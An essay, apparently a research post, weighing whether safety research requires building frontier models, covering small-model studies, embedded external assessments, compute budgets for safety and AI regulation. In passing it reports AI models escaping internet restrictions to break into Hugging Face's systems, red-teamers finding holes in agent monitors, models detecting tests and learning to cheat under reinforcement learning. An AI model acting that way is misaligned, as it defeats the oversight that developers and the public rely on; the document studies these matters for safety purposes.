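The work on emergent misalignment is an encouraging example. Besides fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters, Askin and colleagues pretrained a model the size of GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, on artificial sequences, which let them control how similar the subjects and tasks were. Bad behaviour spread more easily between subjects than between tasks, as it had in a model about a hundred times larger that was trained on completely different data.

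Misalignment also spread more widely from tasks the small model had learned better before the bad training, which would be hard to test in a large model. This result could mean that more capable models are at greater risk, but it comes from six artificial tasks in which "misaligned" only meant following a different rule.

Early research on neurons shows how results from small models can mislead. In 2023 Anthropic researchers studied a one-layer language model and scored how well they could explain its neurons on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0. Results like this helped persuade researchers to stop studying neurons. If Cammarata is right about Qwen3-32B, the conclusion doesn't hold for modern models. We can't attribute the difference to size alone, because the tools have also improved. His 90% is also a rough estimate that depends on what counts as one job.

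A finding from one model can also carry over only partly to others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked Goodfire's sparsity result, which came from one model, on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Number of neurons needed |
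|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | 286,000 |

The larger model needed a smaller share of its neurons but about 20 times as many in total. Explaining every neuron behind an answer would therefore take far more work on a large model, even if each neuron is perfectly clear. The increase varied a lot between families, from 1.4 times in Granite to 20 times in Gemma 3, so a trend in one family is a poor guide to another. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neurons have one main function.

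Findings from small models about how training shapes a model seem more likely to carry over to large models than findings about what a model can't do. Large models are trained in much the same way as small ones but can do things that small ones can't. A researcher who studied only small models might conclude that a model must write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, and Claude Mythos 5.2 would be a counterexample. The *Deep Ignorance* result also needs checking at larger scale, because a much stronger model might work out some of the missing biology from what it knows about the rest of science.

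Large labs use small models too. Anthropic suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku contained interference weights, which are connections that look important but are useless or even harmful, but it could not prove this in such a large model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) therefore trained a one-layer model in which they could measure what the connections did. This is a sensible use of a small model, but the findings still have to be checked in the large one.

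### Who can do this work?

Choosing good questions and spotting wrong results matter in every kind of safety research, and people can learn both by working on small models. Pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning also require people who have done them before. Few people have this experience, and safety groups must compete for them with OpenAI and Anthropic, where even junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year. A safety group that pays $150,000 has to rely on people who care enough about the work to give up more than half of that salary.

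*Deep Ignorance* shows how a group can avoid part of this problem. The paper has only ten authors, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They used EleutherAI's training software and copied the architecture of an earlier family of models, Pythia. They didn't have to invent a new design or tune it until it could compete with the best models of its size.

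AI agents can also do some of the engineering, but a safety group has to check their results especially carefully, because false reassurance about safety can do more harm than no result.

### Which questions get too little attention?

Many outside researchers work on questions that are cheap to study, and the labs study problems that affect their own products. The most neglected questions are probably those that are too expensive for most outsiders to study and not urgent for the labs.

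Much of the research that requires pretraining is hard for university groups to do and a low priority for frontier labs. To learn how a particular kind of training data affects a model's honesty, for example, a group might have to pretrain dozens of models that differ only in their data. If each model had a billion parameters, training them all would cost about as much as a junior researcher at OpenAI earns in a few months. That is a lot for a university group, which would also need someone who knows how to pretrain models. A frontier lab could easily pay for it, but its pretraining experts have a more valuable model to work on.

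Reinforcement learning is harder for a small organisation to study. Frontier labs use it on an enormous scale, and it can teach models to cheat. Outsiders can show this in small models, but without the labs' training environments they can't tell how often it happens in practice.

Long-term work on fully understanding neural networks may also get less attention. It used to be the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. That makes sense for a company whose models have already caused real incidents. The team still does some basic science, and outside groups such as Goodfire can continue the long-term work on open-weight models.

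Repeating other people's studies is another neglected job that a small organisation can do well. Few funders or employers reward researchers for confirming someone else's results. inneratom-ai published its check of Goodfire's sparsity result 18 days after the original paper, using models that anyone can download. Expensive studies are much harder to check. Repeating the central comparison in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $92,000 for two pretraining runs.

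## Must an organisation build frontier models to do useful safety research?

Most of the safety research described so far used models that somebody else had trained. The founders of Anthropic and SSI nonetheless decided to train leading models themselves, and both companies have published their reasons.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the longer text. The company writes there that it exists largely because safety researchers need to work on frontier systems. It gives four main reasons:

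- The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to know how risks and safety methods change as models grow.
- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

In its founding statement of June 2024, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised to build a superintelligence and to work on its safety and abilities "in tandem", advancing the abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

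Anthropic's four reasons show only that safety researchers need access to large models, and another company could in principle provide that access. SSI's plan, by contrast, requires SSI to build the model itself.

The full case for founding a safety-led frontier lab depends on five claims: that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, that only the developers of those models can study them fully, that a safety-minded lab can reach the frontier, that it will spend enough on safety once it gets there, and that the lab's benefits outweigh the harm of adding another competitor.

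### Do some dangers appear only in the most capable models?

Some safety problems appear only in frontier models. In 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A model with 7 billion parameters would almost certainly have failed to do this, so nobody could have discovered the problem by studying one.

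The claim about methods was also reasonable in 2023, because two of Anthropic's examples, Constitutional AI and debate, only work with models that can follow an argument. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles and rewrites them, and the developer then trains it on the rewritten answers. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge.

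But a model that was large in 2023 is no longer hard to get. Anthropic published *Core views* six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Thinking Machines used about that much to pretrain Inkling, which anyone can download. Outsiders can now do many experiments that only a few companies could have done when Anthropic made its case.

Outsiders can't study the newest models this way, because open-weight models trail the best public ones by months and the labs use even better models internally. A danger that first appears in an internal model might not show up in an open one until a year later.

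Anthropic thought that some safety research could be done without a frontier model. In the same essay, it described a plan to study deception by training it into models too weak to do harm, and said it would not try this on models capable of serious damage. Its researchers had also made their early progress in interpretability on small language models.

### How much can outsiders see?

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined nearly finished models through an interface. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged for outside groups to test the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

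Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this isn't enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The Hugging Face incident arose before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and rules, which a tester can't see through an interface. Models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested.

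The alternative is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its staff, systems and documents. METR did the first one in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One person spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

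Dario Amodei then promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's would have access like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
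| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

The terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, acknowledges that the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only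 models, which outsiders know least about. However, it will send an unredacted report to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and say publicly which of its requests OpenAI refused.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits on its work. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

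Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks staff are valuable because they tell an investigator what to look for. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose capable groups, but argues that it has not kept Altman's promise.

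Both points seem fair. Even the restricted arrangement gives Apollo and METR evidence they could not get from open-weight models. But the company being assessed decides what they may see, and it could end the programme when the pilots finish. At banks and nuclear power stations, by contrast, inspectors have a legal right of access. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly, and think a company that refuses a request should have to give a specific reason.

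The published terms also cover only models that OpenAI has trained or is training anyway, so the assessors can't find out how different training data would have changed those models.

Independent evaluators also have to compete for talent. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

### Other ways to get models, chips and money

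Fine-tuning services remove some of the engineering. With Thinking Machines' Tinker, a researcher writes the training program and chooses the data, and the company runs the program on its chips. A university group could fine-tune an open-weight model far too large for its own machines. Tinker uses LoRA, so it can't replace pretraining experiments, and it doesn't give researchers access to the weights of other companies' closed models.

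Fellowships give newcomers several months of pay, advice from an experienced researcher and some compute. Fellows in Anthropic's programme have mostly worked with open models and public interfaces. The programme is a good way into the field, but it shows them little of how Anthropic trains Claude.

Governments pay for some of this research too. The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with grants of up to £1 million. At the prices used earlier, a grant of that size would cover more than 25 pretraining runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*. Public computing facilities can supply chips for work on that scale. Thinking Machines and Nvidia also listed wider access for research institutions among the aims of their partnership, but Nvidia's announcement includes no amount or date.

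These routes provide money, chips or open-weight models. Embedded assessments are the only route that gives outsiders access to a frontier developer's records and internal models.

### Can a safety-minded lab reach the frontier?

Anthropic built frontier models to do safety research, though it started when training them was still cheap. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A lab founded now would face far higher costs and would need customers or very patient investors to pay for each new training run.

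Anthropic chose to rely on customers for money, while SSI chose to rely on investors. SSI's founders wrote that their business model would insulate safety work from "short-term commercial pressures". That may be true for as long as the money lasts. Investors can wait longer than customers, but they also eventually expect a return.

A safety-led lab that falls short of the frontier loses most of the advantage that Anthropic described. If its best model is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, its researchers could study more advanced behaviour by downloading Kimi. They would still control their own model's training data and have a complete record of its training, which is valuable for some questions. But *Deep Ignorance* obtained the same control and records for $476,000, so a lab shouldn't need to spend a billion dollars to get them.

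### Will it spend enough on safety?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more chips between budget meetings, but these sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Mira Murati, who later founded Thinking Machines, was reportedly involved in the decisions. Neither she nor OpenAI answered Kahn's questions.

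One source said nobody had agreed how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation to integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. That could be a sensible way to do safety research, but the change also removed the one commitment that outsiders could have tried to check.

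OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute was smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to compute secured by July 2023. The company had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. A fifth of those would be about 21,000, or 1.2% of its fleet at the end of 2025. The pledge may have covered more, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. Even so, its share would have shrunk quickly, because the fleet was quadrupling every year.

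OpenAI lost people as well. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures as of August 2024, including cofounder John Schulman. Replacing researchers with that much experience takes much longer than restoring a chip budget, which a company can do in one quarter.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI systems took about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators monitor the allocation of compute in future.

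Six per cent is a lot of compute, even if it sounds low for a company that exists to make AI safe. If Anthropic was spending around $26 billion a year on R&D compute in that quarter, as estimated earlier, it was spending about $1.6 billion a year of that on safety work. The billion-dollar lab has $760 million for all its compute over two years. Some safety work needs little compute, so the share of researchers working on safety could be much higher than 6%.

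The figure covers one week and depends on what counts as safety. In *Core views*, Anthropic separated research that makes models behave better from research that checks whether they do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, belongs to the first group and also makes a model much easier to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research, but others in the field disagree. A lab could raise its safety share considerably just by reclassifying such work.

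OpenAI's most recent figure measures the compute used to monitor models, not to research how to make them safe. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The figure still suggests that a large lab can find a fifth more compute when it considers the need urgent.

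### What a fixed safety share would cost a small lab

When safety and capability researchers share one cluster, managers have to weigh their requests against each other. A capability team can often show that an experiment lowered the loss, and a better model brings in money. A safety team may have nothing to show except that it looked for a problem and didn't find one. Safety can lose most of these comparisons even when the managers are careful, especially if the lab is behind its competitors and short of chips.

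If the billion-dollar lab reserved 20% of its compute for safety research, that share would come to $152 million over two years, more than the $114 million for its final run. If it cut everything else in proportion, the final run would shrink from 4.7 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, as assumed earlier, the smaller run would put the lab about one month further behind. Running fewer experiments would add to that delay. Reserving 6% instead would set the lab back roughly eight days.

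Losing a month would hurt a lab that has to impress investors, but it wouldn't ruin it. A lab that wants to protect its safety research could write a share of current compute into its rules, define what counts as safety research, and let an outsider check the figures. As Kahn's sources described it, the Superalignment pledge had none of these safeguards.

### What new labs have published

New labs have done little to show that they would use a frontier position well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023. Mistral came last, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. xAI failed despite having far more chips than the other two, so having the compute doesn't make a company careful.

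Thinking Machines promised at its launch to support outside alignment research by sharing code, data and descriptions of its models. Releasing Inkling's weights provides some of that support, although the model card was short. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes a common belief among safety researchers that Thinking Machines takes safety about as seriously as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, and that Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek take it less seriously. This ranking reflects reputation, so it is weak evidence about a company as young as Thinking Machines.

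SSI has published nothing, and its founding statement gives no way to measure whether safety is still "ahead". Nobody outside SSI would know whether it had decided that safety had fallen behind, or whether it had slowed down in response.

### Which laws apply to a lab without revenue?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Developers face heavier duties if they and companies under the same control had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

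| Duty under SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Also above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information when releasing a new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | No | Yes |
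| Send the state summaries of risks from models used internally | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Most new labs fall below the first threshold, 10^26 operations. Pretraining Inkling took about a ninth of that. The billion-dollar lab's final run would take less than half, and the lab would have to spend nearly a third of its compute budget on one model to exceed the threshold.

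A richer lab could cross the compute threshold and still avoid most of the duties if its revenue were low enough. SSI has no product to earn revenue from, and Nvidia's sales don't count towards SSI's revenue unless Nvidia controls the company. Mistral, at about $400 million a year, would also be below the revenue threshold. SpaceXAI is not exempt, because its parent company's revenue counts.

The revenue threshold spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, which is reasonable for a company with ten employees, but it works poorly for a lab like SSI. Such a lab might train an extremely capable model and only use it internally, in which case it wouldn't even have to publish the basic information. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to send anyone its risk assessment beforehand.

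The threshold is lower in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the developer earns. Inkling's pretraining took just over that. The developer of such a model must assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but only if it offers the model in the EU. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as Charnock and colleagues note.

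An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. For a new lab that releases nothing, safety depends mostly on what its founders choose to do.

### Does the benefit outweigh the added competition?

Anthropic admitted in *Core views* that a safety-led lab might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on outdated systems. It thought that, besides doing research, somebody also had to learn how to build the latest safety methods into real products.

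Andy Matuschak, an independent software researcher, found this unpersuasive. In his notes on the essay, he objected that Anthropic had said nothing about incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, so the claim that they would hold back needed a much longer defence. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

Anthropic's later history supports the first objection. In 2023 it wrote that it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it had waited to release Claude until the gap to the best public models had narrowed. By December 2026 it sold the leading public model and was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Critics of new labs also see a wider pattern, in which people worried about safety leave one lab to found another, which then needs chips,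 customers and investors like the rest.

Anthropic has a better answer to the second objection than it did in 2023. Mowshowitz points out that Altman promised embedded evaluators in response to Anthropic's own promise. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman agreed publicly that AI development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An outside critic probably couldn't have got either result by asking. But OpenAI then delivered much less access than Altman had promised, so Anthropic's influence has limits.

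Defenders of new labs can also argue that competition would be fierce even without them. Chips were scarce in 2026, so most of the chips a new lab rented would otherwise have gone to another developer. The billion-dollar lab's 14,500 chips are about 0.1% of the world's AI compute, which is too little to change how fast the leading labs advance. But a lab that small also has hardly any influence over them. If it grows large enough for OpenAI to copy its safety practices, OpenAI will also feel pressure to keep up with its models.

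The one billion dollars that might fund a frontier lab could in theory cover the pretraining for about 2,100 projects the size of *Deep Ignorance*. This comparison is a little unfair, because investors put money into SSI hoping for a profit and wouldn't have given it to university groups. The more realistic trade-off is in researchers' time, because a senior safety researcher who spends two years raising money and finding chips can't spend those years on safety research.

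The case for founding Anthropic was strong in 2021, when frontier runs were cheap, good open-weight models were rare and no developer gave outside researchers access. It is much weaker for a lab founded now. A researcher who wants to study the most capable models in 2027 could probably start sooner at an existing developer, or at one of the groups to which OpenAI has given access, than at a new company.

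The exception is an organisation that thinks a different kind of system would be safer than today's models. Access to Claude or GPT-6 wouldn't help it much in testing that idea, because somebody has to build the alternative first. Even then, the early experiments may fit on a small cluster, and the founders could wait for the results before trying to train a frontier model.
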